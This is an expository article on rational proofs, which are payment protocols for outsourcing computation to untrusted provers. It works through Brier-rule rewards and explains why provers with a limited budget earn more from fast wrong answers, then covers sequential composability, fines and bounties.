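# Costly computation in rational proofs: when fast wrong answers pay more than correct ones

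## Paying a stronger computer for a correct answer

A rational proof is a protocol for buying the result of a computation from someone the buyer has no reason to trust. The buyer, called the *verifier*, has a problem too large for its own machine. For example, a phone may need statistics on a database stored in the cloud, or a research project may want to send pieces of an enormous calculation to volunteers' home computers. The seller, called the *prover*, does the computation, bears its cost and sends back an answer. The verifier then runs a check that takes far less work than redoing the computation, and pays a sum that depends on the prover's messages and the outcome of the check. The protocol's designer chooses the payment formula so that a correct answer earns the prover the most on average.

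*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced the idea. Since the 1980s, cryptography had offered verifiers a stronger guarantee through *interactive proofs*, in which the prover and verifier exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects the claimed answer. No prover, however powerful or ill-intentioned, can make the verifier accept a false answer except with negligible probability. *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (Azar, 2014) gives the obvious way to pay for such a proof, which is to give the prover a thousand dollars if the proof convinces the verifier and nothing if it does not.

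That guarantee takes a lot of work. Campanelli and Datta, in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, put the prover's typical overhead for a cryptographic proof at a thousand or more times the computation itself. The verifier also has to read its whole input, and Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, explain why with an example. Suppose the question is whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any one bit changes the right answer, but a verifier that reads only a small share of the bits will most likely miss the change. If it accepts the right answer for the original string, it will usually accept the same answer for the altered string, where it is wrong.

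A rational proof ensures that a prover who wants money has no reason to send a wrong answer, but the verifier may still accept one if it is sent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a prover with some outside motive for a wrong answer, such as a saboteur. The scheme also needs a verifier that pays. Azar and Micali assumed this, as Campanelli and Datta point out, and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release money automatically, now offer one way to enforce it. In exchange for these assumptions, the verifier sometimes needs to read only a single bit.

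### The definition

Write *f* for the function that the verifier wants to evaluate and *x* for the input. In the form that Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, use, a rational proof for *f* consists of a protocol between prover and verifier and a *reward* function, which turns the messages and the verifier's coin tosses into a payment that is never negative. Two conditions must hold for every input:

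- If the prover follows the protocol honestly, the verifier ends up with the correct value *f*(*x*).
- No other prover has a higher expected reward than the honest one. The expectation is an average over the coin tosses of both parties.

The original 2012 definition was slightly stricter because it required every wrong answer to earn strictly less than the right one. Later papers state this requirement separately, using a quantity called the *reward gap*. The reward gap Δ(*x*) is the smallest amount by which the expected reward of a prover that always answers wrongly on input *x* falls short of the honest prover's. A prover that answers wrongly with probability ε loses at least εΔ(*x*), so showing that Δ is positive also covers provers that cheat only some of the time. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, write the guaranteed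 loss as 1/*u* and call *u* the "utility gap", so in their notation a smaller gap is better because it means a larger loss for wrong answers.

The condition that rewards are never negative means that the prover puts down no deposit and the verifier cannot fine it. At worst, a prover that sends rubbish earns nothing.

### Counting 1s while reading one bit

In the standard small example, the verifier needs to find the number of 1s in a string of *n* bits.

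1. The prover announces a count. Dividing it by *n* gives the announced fraction *q*.
2. The verifier picks one of the *n* positions at random and reads the bit there.
3. If the bit is 1, the verifier pays 2*q*(2−*q*). If it is 0, the verifier pays 2(1−*q*²).

This payment is *Brier's rule*, one of the proper scoring rules, formulas that economists and statisticians use to pay forecasters for honest probabilities. The main insight of the 2012 paper was to link these rules to computation. A prover that announces "seven out of ten" has in effect forecast a 70% chance that a randomly picked bit will be 1, and the verifier can pay for that forecast like any other. Brier's rule usually gives scores between −2 and 0; Azar and Micali added 2 so that the prover never owes money.

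To see why honesty pays best, let *p* be the true fraction of 1s. The verifier reads a 1 with probability *p*, so the expected reward is

*p* · 2*q*(2−*q*) + (1−*p*) · 2(1−*q*²) = 2(1 − *p* + *p*²) − 2(*p*−*q*)².

The prover cannot affect the first term on the right. The second is a penalty that is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Any false announcement therefore lowers the expected reward by 2(*p*−*q*)². A wrong count is off by at least one bit in *n*, so the reward gap is 2/*n*².

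The table shows the payments for ten bits of which seven are 1 (own calculation).

| Announced count | Payment if the bit is 1 | Payment if the bit is 0 | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (true) | 1.82 | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 1.68 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The verifier reads one bit, pays the prover, and relies on the prover wanting the extra two hundredths. It never learns whether the count was right. The count also shows whether the number of 1s is odd, which no verifier could establish from one bit by ordinary proof.

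The extra two hundredths are not much, though, and they shrink quickly as problems grow. Azar and Micali first used the method on a far harder problem, counting how many of the 2ⁿ possible settings of a logical formula's *n* yes-or-no variables make it true. The prover sends its count, the verifier tries one random setting, and Brier's rule determines the payment. But a count that is off by one costs the prover only 2/2²ⁿ. With twenty variables this is about two trillionths of the payment unit (own calculation), and the prover would have to care about sums that small for the incentive to work. Azar names this as a weakness of the early protocols, and his thesis is limited to problems where the loss from a wrong answer shrinks only polynomially, as 2/*n*² does.

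### From reward to profit

So far the prover's work has cost it nothing. Now let its *cost* be what it spends on computing and on taking part in the protocol, and its *profit* be the reward minus the cost. A prover that maximizes profit may prefer to skip the work. The simplest way to do this, which Azar mentions, is to give a default answer such as 0 to every question.

The ten-bit example has this problem. Suppose payments are in dollars and examining each bit costs the prover one cent. The honest prover earns $1.58, spends $0.10 and keeps $1.48. A *careless prover*, one that answers after spending less than the honest prover, can announce five without examining any bits and keep $1.50 (own calculation).

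For a single problem, the remedy is to multiply all payments by some factor *M*. Honest work is more profitable whenever cheating loses more in reward than it saves in cost, and *M* increases the loss without changing the saving. With *M* = 10, the honest prover keeps $15.70 and the careless one $15.00. Campanelli and Gennaro show that, in general, the honest prover with cost *C* makes more profit than every prover whose probability of a wrong answer exceeds *C*/(*M*Δ).

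This formula also shows how much the verifier must pay to deter errors. In the example, *C* is 0.10 and Δ is 0.02, so a factor of 10 guarantees only that provers who err more than half the time lose out. Lowering that threshold to one error in a hundred requires *M* = 500, and the verifier then pays $790 on average for ten cents' worth of computing (own calculation). A larger reward gap would provide the same guarantee for less money, which is why designers of these protocols care so much about Δ. At any value of *M*, the prover that announces five without looking still collects 95% of the honest reward.

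### Graded and all-or-nothing rewards

Brier's rule reduces the reward by the square of the error, so an answer close to the truth earns nearly the full amount, and even a poor guess earns something. *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2017) contrasts these graded payments with a second family, in which the verifier runs a check and pays a fixed sum *R* if everything passes and zero otherwise. Any interactive proof can serve as the check, even one that misses most false claims. An ordinary proof system must catch nearly all of them, but here the chance of missing a false claim can be as high as 1 − 1/*n*ᵏ for some fixed number *k*, and with a suitable *R* the expected loss still makes cheating unattractive. The paper calls such a check a *weak interactive proof*.

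In a simple example from Azar's thesis, the prover writes down the output of every gate in the circuit that computes the answer. The verifier picks one gate at random, checks whether its output follows from its inputs, and pays $1000 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The prover must fix all the values before the verifier picks a gate. Otherwise, the prover could tailor them to that gate.

The same method works for the ten-bit count. The prover writes down a running total after each bit, starting from zero, and the verifier picks one of the ten steps at random and checks whether the total rose by exactly the value of that bit. If the final total is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and the verifier finds an error with a probability of at least one in ten. Setting *R* at 1.58 gives the honest prover the same expected payment as before. A prover that falsifies a single step expects 1.42,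 a loss of about 0.16, compared with 0.02 under Brier's rule. A prover that examines nothing and flips a coin at each step to decide whether to add 1 passes half the time and expects 0.79, compared with the 1.50 it could have earned under Brier's rule by announcing five (own calculation).

The verifier does about as much work in both versions, but the all-or-nothing version separates honest from careless provers much more sharply. It doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a careless prover still earns half the reward for almost no effort. The careless prover earns that much only because each step here is a guess between two possibilities, and it would earn less if the steps were harder to guess.

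### The line of work

After the 2012 paper, Azar and Micali moved on in 2013 to verifiers that run in logarithmic time, so doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed amount of checking. In 2014, Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald limited the prover to realistic computing power and called the result a rational argument. Their paper also introduced the reward gap in its present form. The follow-up, *Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubáček and colleagues, 2015; published in 2016), extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

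All of these protocols carry a *stand-alone* guarantee, which covers a verifier that delegates one problem to a prover with no other work. In two papers, from 2015 and 2017, Campanelli and Gennaro study a prover that has a queue of paid problems and a *budget*, a fixed total of computing effort to spread over them. They found in 2015 that under some of the protocols such a prover earns more from many fast wrong answers than from one correct answer. Multiplying the payments does not help, because the rewards for wrong answers grow by the same factor.

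## Calculating what fast wrong answers earn

When the prover has only one problem to solve, larger payments make honest work the most profitable choice. The argument for this relies on an assumption that fails once the prover has a queue of problems.

### One problem: what a larger payment buys

Let the honest prover expect a reward *R* at a cost *C*, and let some careless prover expect a smaller reward *r* at a smaller cost *c*. Honest work is at least as profitable when

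*R* − *r* ≥ *C* − *c*.

Multiplying all payments by *M* changes the left side to *M*(*R* − *r*). A prover that always answers wrongly gives up at least *M* times the reward gap Δ and saves at most *C*, so any *M* of at least *C*/Δ is enough against such provers. For provers that are wrong only with probability ε, the error threshold from the previous section gives *M* = *C*/(εΔ).

These multipliers can be enormous. Suppose the string in the bit-counting protocol that pays by Brier's rule has 1,000 bits, and costs and payments are both measured in units of the cost of examining one bit. Counting honestly costs 1,000, and the reward gap of 2/*n*² is two millionths, so deterring provers that are always wrong takes an *M* of 500 million. Deterring every prover that is wrong more than 1% of the time takes an *M* of about 5×10¹⁰. At one cent per bit, that larger *M* means the verifier pays between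 $750 million and $1 billion for ten dollars' worth of counting (own calculation). In their 2015 paper, Campanelli and Gennaro misprint the gap as *n*² in the worked example, but their derivation just before it gives 2/*n*², as does the later restatement by Campanelli and colleagues.

Payments this large are acceptable in theory. In their 2017 paper, Campanelli and Gennaro explain that the reward gap should shrink no faster than one over a polynomial, because the total payment then stays below a polynomial too. Here *M* is *n*³/(2ε), which meets that requirement but is still a large sum to pay.

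The multiplier *C*/(εΔ) is a worst-case figure, though. It guards against a prover that does none of the work and still misses by only one bit, which is hard to do. Against a particular strategy, the multiplier only has to reach (*C* − *c*)/(*R* − *r*). Suppose nine-tenths of 1,000 bits are 1, and a prover reads all but one, chosen at random, and guesses that the unread bit is a 1. It saves one unit of effort, is wrong one time in ten, and loses an average of two ten-millionths of a unit of reward. An *M* of 5 million deters it, while the general formula gives 5 billion for an error rate of 10%. The verifier would still pay about $91,000 for the count (own calculation).

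Changing how the verifier checks the answer helps more than refining *M*. If the prover writes down running totals and the verifier tests one of them, the reward gap is at least *R*/*n*, and the 1% guarantee costs $1 million (own calculation). That is still far too much to pay for ten dollars of work, but roughly a thousandth of the cost under Brier's rule.

### Many problems and one budget

Campanelli and Gennaro keep the counting protocol but give the prover a long sequence of *n*-bit strings, each with its own payment. The prover has a budget of *n* units of effort, just enough to count one string honestly.

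If a share *p* of that string's bits are 1, the honest prover expects a reward of 2(*p*² − *p* + 1). This is 1.5 when half the bits are 1 and rises to its maximum of 2 when all the bits are the same.

The careless prover in their example picks a count at random, anywhere from 0 to *n*, and sends it off at a cost of one unit. To find what this earns, multiply out the earlier formula for the expected reward of announcing a share *q*:

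2 − 2*p* + 4*pq* − 2*q*².

Now average over all the counts it might pick. The average of *q* is 1/2 and the average of *q*² is (2*n*+1)/(6*n*). The two terms containing *p* cancel, which leaves

2 − (2*n*+1)/(3*n*).

For long strings, a random guess earns about 4/3 on average, whatever the string contains. Two guesses therefore earn about 2.67 for two units of effort, while one honest count earns at most 2 for *n* units. In *n* units, a prover that only guesses can answer up to *n* problems. With 1,000-bit strings, it can earn about 1,333 in the time the honest prover needs to earn 2 or less.

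The multiplier is no help here. Suppose a careless strategy earns *r* per problem at a cost of *c*. The budget *n* covers *n*/*c* such answers, so honest work pays only if

*M* · *R* ≥ *M* · *r* · *n*/*c*,

and *M* cancels. The prover spends the same budget either way, so its bill for electricity and hardware cancels too.

In the single-problem argument, the cost of honest work was fixed, so a large enough *M* could always exceed it. A prover with a queue also faces an opportunity cost, because while it counts one string it gives up the reward it could have collected on others. The verifier pays those rewards, so this cost grows exactly as fast as *M*. Raising *M* to 5×10¹⁰, which gave a 1% guarantee for one problem, would leave the verifier owing about $670 billion for 1,000 random numbers (own calculation).

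### Better ways of being careless

Random guessing is a weak strategy, and a scheme should be tested against stronger ones. A prover that always announces *n*/2 makes no more effort than the random guesser but earns more. Its reward is always 1.5, as it was for the prover that announced five in the ten-bit example, so it collects 1,500 over 1,000 problems (own calculation).

A second strategy is to sample ten positions at random, with repeats allowed, and announce the share of 1s among those bits as the share for the whole string. Under Brier's rule, an announcement loses twice its squared error. The average squared error of a sample of *k* bits is *p*(1−*p*)/*k*, so the sampler expects to lose 2*p*(1−*p*)/*k*. For ten bits and *p* = 0.9, that is 0.018. The sampler therefore earns 1.802 on average, compared with the honest prover's 1.82, and does a hundredth of the work.

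The table compares these strategies for 1,000-bit strings containing 900 ones, with a budget of 1,000 (own calculation). The last column gives the total when the verifier subtracts 1.5 from every payment.

| Strategy | Cost per problem | Expected reward per problem | Problems answered | Total reward | Total after subtracting 1.5 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count every bit | 1,000 | 1.820 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
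| Read 10 bits | 10 | 1.802 | 100 | 180.2 | 30.2 |
| Always announce 500 | 1 | 1.500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Announce a random count | 1 | 1.333 | 1,000 | 1,333 | −167 |

The most profitable careless strategy depends on how many problems are waiting. With 1,000 waiting, announcing 500 every time earns the most of the four strategies. With only 100 waiting, it earns 150, while the sampler earns 180.

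The sampler's answers are close to the truth but rarely correct. If the true count were 903, a sampler that reads ten bits would always be wrong, because its answers are multiples of 100. Its expected reward would still be 1.807 out of a possible 1.825 (own calculation). Such answers might be acceptable to a verifier that wanted an estimate, but they are nearly worthless to one that needs to know whether the count is odd or reaches an exact threshold.

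The sampler's loss doesn't depend on the length of the string. Sampling ten bits gives the same accuracy for a billion-bit string as for a thousand-bit one, so the loss stays at 0.018 while the number of answers a sampler can give with the effort of one honest count grows from 100 to 100 million. The same holds for the protocol that counts the satisfying settings of a logical formula. With twenty variables, an honest prover that tries every setting makes about a million trials, while a sampler could answer some 105,000 such problems with the same effort (own calculation).

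A careless prover loses even less if it already knows something about the inputs. If the share of 1s varies from string to string around 90%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a prover that has noticed this can announce 900 every time without reading anything and lose only 0.0008 per problem on average (own calculation). A test of a payment scheme therefore has to specify which inputs the verifier will send and what the prover may already know about them.

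### Subtracting a constant

Since the fixed answer always earns 1.5, subtracting 1.5 from every payment would reduce its earnings to zero, but it would also make some payments negative. A prover that announces 1,000 and meets a 0 would in effect owe the verifier a fine of 1.5, and the verifier would probably need a deposit to be sure of collecting it. Campanelli and Datta list not needing a deposit as one of the attractions of rational proofs.

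Adding a constant to every payment doesn't change which answer pays best on a single problem. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they write some payments as negative to make the penalties visible, and note that a shift can make them non-negative. With a queue of problems, the constant matters because the prover collects it for each answer and can give more answers. The 2 that Azar and Micali added to Brier's rule is therefore part of why fast wrong answers pay.

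Subtracting 1.5 stops the crudest strategies. The prover that always announces 500 now earns nothing, and the random guesser loses about a sixth of a unit per problem. The sampler is hardly affected, earning 0.302 per problem against the honest prover's 0.32, and 30.2 against 0.32 over the whole budget. The prover that knows its strings and announces 900 without looking earns still more, about 320 over 1,000 problems (own calculation).

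The subtraction also reduces honest provers' expected reward to 2(*p* − 1/2)², which is zero for a string with equally many 1s and 0s. A larger constant reduces it further. To stop the ten-bit sampler at *p* = 0.9, the verifier would have to subtract slightly more than 1.80. The honest prover would then keep less than 0.02 for that string and lose 0.30 on an evenly divided one. Even then, a prover that read twenty bits instead of ten would earn about 25 times as much as the honest one (own calculation). A suitable constant would have to depend on *p*, which the verifier is paying to find out.

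The payment formula has two faults. An uninformed answer can always earn 1.5, and the payment barely changes near the truth. An announcement that is off by one percentage point loses 0.0002, and one that is off by ten points loses 0.02. Subtracting a constant lowers the payment for an uninformed answer but doesn't increase the penalty for small errors. A prover can get a nearly right answer with very little work. Most of the effort of an honest count goes into the small improvement from nearly right to exactly right, for which the verifier pays almost nothing.

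Campanelli and Gennaro make the same diagnosis in general terms in 2017, stating that the problem affects all the scoring-rule protocols in four earlier papers, two by Azar and Micali and two by Guo and colleagues. The 2015 paper works out only the counting protocol in detail, so for the others the claim rests on the form of the reward. That is good support when Brier's rule pays for a quantity that a prover can estimate by sampling. For protocols that chain many such steps together, the claim would be more convincing with an explicit calculation.

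Switching from graded to all-or-nothing payments doesn't by itself reduce what fast wrong answers earn relative to correct ones. Chen and colleagues show how to turn any payment between 0 and 1 into a lottery. The verifier tosses a few extra coins and pays 1 with a probability equal to the original payment, apart from a small rounding error, and pays 0 otherwise. In the counting protocol, with payments halved to fit the range, an honest prover has a 91% chance of the prize at *p* = 0.9. A prover that always announces 500 has a 75% chance (own calculation).

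### When the problem arises

Two conditions have to hold together: the prover's budget must bind, and there must be more paid problems than it can solve honestly.

Volunteer computing meets both conditions. Campanelli and Gennaro describe projects that send out many tasks while provers compete to solve as many as possible. A volunteer's home computer has a fixed number of idle hours, and projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home reward volunteers with points, which can't be exchanged for more hardware. Campanelli and colleagues name these projects as a natural use for rational arguments because the points give participants a reason to cooperate, but the points also encourage quick answers, which a stand-alone guarantee doesn't address.

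Fast wrong answers can earn more even when the queue has only one more problem than the prover can solve correctly within its budget. Suppose a prover has ten strings of 1,000 bits, each with 900 1s, and can read 9,000 bits in total. It earns 16.38 if it counts nine strings honestly and skips the tenth, but 18.20 if it reads 900 randomly chosen bits of each string (own calculation). The verifier then receives ten estimates, none of which it can rely on, instead of nine correct counts.

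The problem disappears if the prover can buy as much computing as it likes at a fixed price. It can then rent another machine for each string, so working honestly on one takes nothing away from the others. Each problem becomes a separate decision, the cost of honest work is a market price that *M* doesn't affect, and the single-problem argument applies again. A cloud provider with plenty of spare capacity is close to this case, but one running at full capacity isn't, at least until it can install more machines.

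A designer needs to know how much one more unit of computing is worth to the prover, and whether that value rises with the payments. A larger *M* works if the value stays fixed, but has no effect if it rises in proportion to the payments, as it does under a fixed budget. A tight hardware market may fall in between, because higher payments could lead provers to bid up the price of the same machines.

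A deadline also limits how many problems a prover can answer. Campanelli and Gennaro point out that cost can stand for time, in which case the careless prover answers up to *n* problems while the honest one answers one. Even a prover with money to spend has a budget in this sense if it has only one machine and one afternoon.

Fast wrong answers also stop earning more than correct ones if each prover gets only one problem, since the prover then has no others to spend the saved effort on. The verifier has to enforce that limit, though. On an open network, a prover could register under a thousand names and receive a thousand problems.

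### The utility gap addresses a different weakness

Chen and colleagues also worry about provers that don't bother to compute the right answer, but their reason is that a real service provider may not care about losing a fraction of a cent. They measure protection by the utility gap *u*, which comes from the group's earlier paper *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), a study of verifiers that cross-check several provers' answers. A wrong answer costs the prover more than 1/*u* in expected payment, so a small *u* protects the verifier even against provers that respond only to large losses.

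The size of a loss matters relative to the money at stake, so Chen and colleagues compare protocols by holding the verifier's total payment constant, at 1 for convenience. They call this total the "budget", which is separate from the prover's budget of computing effort. If the verifier's budget is *B*, the guaranteed loss is *B*/*u* instead of 1/*u*. With a budget of 1, the counting protocol for 1,000 bits has a utility gap of about a million (own calculation), which is poor protection against an indifferent prover.

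Other protocols do far better. In one, the verifier asks a yes-or-no question for which a "yes" has a checkable proof, such as whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true. The verifier pays 1/2 for "no" without checking. For "yes", it checks the proof and pays 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. A false "yes" passes with probability at most 1/3, so it earns at most 1/3 on average, where "no" would have earned 1/2. A false "no" earns 1/2 where a proven "yes" would have earned 1. A wrong answer therefore lowers the prover's expected payment by at least a sixth of the maximum, however large the problem.

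That guarantee is strong for one problem but gives no protection against a prover with a limited computing budget. Answering "no" takes no work and always earns 1/2. If finding one proof takes as much effort as sending 1,000 answers, a prover can earn 1 by finding the proof or 500 by answering "no" to 1,000 problems (own calculation). Chen and colleagues don't claim to prevent this, since the provers in their model have unlimited computing power and never have to choose between problems.

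Campanelli and Datta instead measure the loss as a share of the honest prover's reward. Multiplying a weak protocol's payments can't make it look strong on this measure, because *M* cancels out of the ratio. For the ten-bit sampler, the loss is about 1% of the honest reward (own calculation). Like the utility gap, that figure leaves out the 99% of the effort that the sampler saves.

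## The condition a safe payment scheme must meet

A prover with a queue of problems can spend the effort it saves on one problem on the others, so a safe scheme has to limit what the prover earns per unit of effort. Campanelli and Gennaro defined this requirement formally in 2015 and revised the definition in 2017.

### Sequential composability

Suppose the verifier draws problems *x*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ from a probability distribution *D*. An honest prover solves *x* at a cost of *C*(*x*) and expects a reward of *R*(*x*). Another prover works on the other *k* problems instead, spending *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ on them and expecting rewards of *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ. Under the 2015 definition, a rational proof is *ε-sequentially composable* for *D* if every such prover satisfies

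*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ − *R*(*x*) ≤ ε whenever *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ ≤ *C*(*x*).

In other words, spreading the cost of one honest run over several problems earns at most ε more than the honest run.

The 2017 version caps the number of problems at *K*, so the inequality has to hold only for *k* up to *K*. The cap matters when answers take almost no computation to produce. If the correct answer is a random-looking string of 32 bits, a blind guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries, so 4.3 billion guesses would earn as much on average as one honest answer. With a cap of a million problems, guessing earns on average at most about 0.02% of one honest reward (own calculation).

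### Testing one problem at a time

Checking the definition directly would mean examining every way of splitting a budget. For all-or-nothing rewards, there is a sufficient test that looks at a single problem. Suppose every problem has the same honest cost *C* and the same reward *R*. A prover that spends *c* on a problem has an *effort share* of γ = *c*/*C*. The scheme passes if, for every prover,

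chance of collecting *R* ≤ γ + ε.

A prover that does 30% of the work may then collect the reward at most 30% of the time, plus ε. The proof takes three steps:

1. On problem *i*, the prover spends *c*ᵢ and collects *R* with a probability of at most *c*ᵢ/*C* + ε. Its expected reward is therefore at most *R*(*c*ᵢ/*C* + ε).
2. Over *k* problems, this adds up to at most *R*(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ)/*C* + *kR*ε.
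3. The costs add up to at most *C*, so the first term is at most *R*. The prover therefore earns at most *kR*ε more than one honest answer would.

The ε in the test must be much smaller than the advantage the verifier will tolerate. To keep the advantage below 1% of *R* over 1,000 problems, ε must be at most one in 100,000 (own calculation). Raising the payments does not affect whether a scheme passes, because the test contains only probabilities and effort shares.

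For graded payments, the test compares the prover's share of the honest reward with its share of the honest effort. The counting protocol with Brier's rule fails this test badly. On the 1,000-bit strings with 900 ones, the prover that samples ten bits gets 99% of the reward for 1% of the effort, so ε would have to be 0.98. Over 100 problems, *kR*ε is then 178, which equals the sampler's gain over the honest prover in the earlier table (own calculation).

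The test also covers a case that the definition can miss. Suppose a careless strategy costs 0.6*C* and collects the reward nine times in ten, and no cheaper strategy ever collects anything. With a budget of *C*, the prover can use it only once and expects 0.9*R*, less than the *R* from one honest run. With a budget of 3*C*, the prover can use it five times and expects 4.5*R*, while an honest prover earns 3*R* (own calculation). The definition compares the careless prover with a single honest run and doesn't rule this strategy out if the costs are fixed amounts. The test rules it out because 0.9 is far more than 0.6. For a budget of *b* honest runs, the same proof limits the total to *bR* + *kR*ε, so a designer should aim to pass the test even though the definition requires less.

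### Why the inputs must be random

For any single input, some prover already has the answer. In *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) give the example of testing whether a number is prime. For any given number, either the program that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" is correct, and both take almost no time. So no scheme could satisfy a definition that covered every prover and every fixed input. If the verifier draws the input at random from a large set, a prover with stored answers profits only when the draw matches one of them.

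How often that happens sets a lower limit on ε. If a prover's stored answers cover 1% of the draws, ε must be at least about 0.01, and 1,000 answers that take almost no computation would earn about 10*R* (own calculation). A verifier that keeps sending the same popular queries faces this problem.

Provers can also reuse earlier work. A prover that has counted the 1s in a string can count them in a copy with one changed bit by checking only that bit, if it knows which bit changed. Inputs that the verifier draws independently rarely overlap this much, but successive versions of a database do.

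Stored and reused answers can be correct, in which case the verifier pays the full price for little work but still gets the right answers. A scheme that fails the test only because of such shortcuts may be too expensive but still reliable.

### The Unique Inner State Assumption

Random inputs don't prove that a computation takes effort. Someone might find a shortcut that works on most inputs, and for most useful functions nobody can rule that out. The 2015 paper deals with this by assumption. Under the *Unique Inner State Assumption*, a prover that spends a share γ of the honest cost gives the correct answer with a probability of at most

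γ + (1 − γ)ε.

A prover could achieve this by tossing a weighted coin, doing the whole computation with probability γ and guessing otherwise, where ε is the chance that a guess is right. The assumption therefore means that no method of saving effort gets more answers right than this mixture for the same effort.

In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (2008), Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues introduced the assumption in a form that is easier to satisfy. They define a computation's *inner state* as the algorithm's definition and the record of every intermediate result, and assume that a prover can't produce the whole record correctly without doing the work. The 2015 version assumes this of the final answer alone.

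The difference matters when a computation has a time-consuming step that rarely changes the result. Suppose the last pass over some data takes a tenth of the time and changes one answer in a thousand. A prover that skips it is right 99.9% of the time, and can send ten answers in the time nine honest ones take, collecting 9.99*R* on average instead of 9*R* (own calculation). It can't produce the full record without the last pass if that pass's intermediate results are hard to guess.

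A large number of possible answers isn't enough either. A count of the 1s among 1,000 bits has 1,001 possible values. But if each bit is independently a 1 with a probability of 90%, a prover that always announces 900 is right about 4% of the time. With the computation needed for one honest count, it can give this answer 1,000 times and collect about 42*R* on average, even if the verifier recounts the bits every time (own calculation).

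### Fines and bounties

Belenkiy and colleagues worried about guessing because they wanted a bank to outsource the checking of electronic coins. Nearly all the coins would be valid, so a lazy prover could answer "valid" every time. They also report that users of SETI@home had modified the software to claim more credit. One modified version did no computation and sent back made-up results.

In their scheme, the verifier recomputes a random share of the answers. It pays the reward for every answer except those it finds wrong, and it fines the prover for each of those. The fine must be large enough to cancel what the prover earns from unchecked careless answers. If the verifier checks 10% of the answers and a lazy prover is right 99% of the time, the verifier catches an error in only one answer in a thousand. The fine must then be 999 times the reward to bring the lazy prover's expected payment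 to zero (own calculation).

To avoid such fines, Belenkiy and colleagues make the prover send a *hash* of the computation's inner state with each answer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably when the data changes. The prover now needs the correct hash as well as the correct answer, and a guess at a 160-bit hash is right once in 2¹⁶⁰ tries. With a 10% chance of a check, the fine falls to about ten times the reward.

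The hash requires the prover to follow the verifier's algorithm step by step. A prover that used a faster correct method would produce a different record and pay the fine. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the verifier has to supply them.

These fines also protect a verifier against provers with a queue of jobs, although Belenkiy and colleagues consider one job at a time. A prover that does half the work on each answer is right half the time. If each answer has a 10% chance of being checked and the fine is ten rewards, this prover expects 0.45 of a reward per answer. Two such answers take the same effort as one honest answer but earn 0.9 of a reward instead of a full one (own calculation). Subtracting a constant from every payment could not provide this protection, whereas fines can because they fall only on wrong answers.

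They even limit saboteurs, which rational proofs don't. The verifier gives work only to provers with enough credit to pay a fine, so a saboteur has to earn credit with correct answers. If the verifier checks 10% of answers and the fine is 50 times the reward, a saboteur can send wrong answers at most about 20% of the time without running out of credit (own calculation).

Their other proposal is for the verifier to give the same job to two provers and recompute it only when the answers differ. Two lazy provers that send the same made-up answer would both collect the reward, so the verifier offers a *bounty* to a prover that gives the correct answer when the other doesn't. Belenkiy and colleagues show that the bounty must be at least the reward divided by the chance that a lazy answer is wrong. With hashes, a lazy answer is almost always wrong, so the minimum bounty is about equal to the reward.

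This calculation doesn't apply to a queue. When everyone else is lazy, a prover that does one honest computation earns its reward plus the bounty, which together equal two rewards. If a lazy answer takes a thousandth of the effort, the prover could earn 1,000 rewards by being lazy too. The bounty would have to be about 999 rewards to make honest work as profitable (own calculation), though the verifier would pay it only when it catches a lazy prover.

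Campanelli and Gennaro (2015) object to the scheme of rewards and fines. Checking may mean redoing the whole computation, so the verifier saves work only on average over many jobs. The rewards might require an "infinite" budget, and the verifier has no way to make a cheating prover pay its fines. They conclude that the scheme best suits volunteer projects, where the rewards are points.

Belenkiy and colleagues require provers to have the credit to pay a fine in advance and suggest holding the fine in escrow, so the objection about unpaid fines is too strong. A better objection is that the required deposit is large. If the verifier checks 1% of the answers, the fine is about 100 times the reward, and a newcomer must deposit that much before its first job (own calculation). Belenkiy and colleagues themselves warn that high fines make it harder for provers to take part.

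### Writing down every gate

The 2015 paper gives two simple schemes that pass the effort-share test without fines or deposits. One is Azar and Micali's all-or-nothing check of a random gate. The prover writes all the circuit's wire values to trusted storage, so it can't change them later. If the chosen gate reads part of the problem's input, the verifier checks those bits too.

Suppose cost is the number of gates the prover writes down. A prover that writes 400 gates of a 1,000-gate circuit has an effort share of 40%. At most 400 gates can pass the check, so the prover collects *R* at most 40% of the time. The same argument works for any number of gates, so the scheme meets the condition with ε = 0.

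The result depends on this way of counting cost. Campanelli and Gennaro point out that if computing a gate costs a dollar and writing down its value is free, the proof needs a further assumption about how well a prover can guess gate values. Even that assumption may not be enough, because a gate can pass the check with wrong values. An AND, OR or XOR gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 0, so in a circuit of such gates, a prover can write 0 on every wire and only the gates that read the problem's input can fail the check. If the circuit has a million gates and 1,000 of them read the input, the prover collects *R* at least 99.9% of the time without computing anything (own calculation).

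A designer should therefore use this scheme only if writing or storing the values really is the main expense. For most computations it isn't.

### Recomputing one answer in *m*

The other scheme uses the random recomputation from Belenkiy and colleagues without the fines. The prover sends answers to a batch of *m* problems. The verifier picks one problem at random, solves it, and pays *R* for the whole batch if the two answers agree and nothing otherwise.

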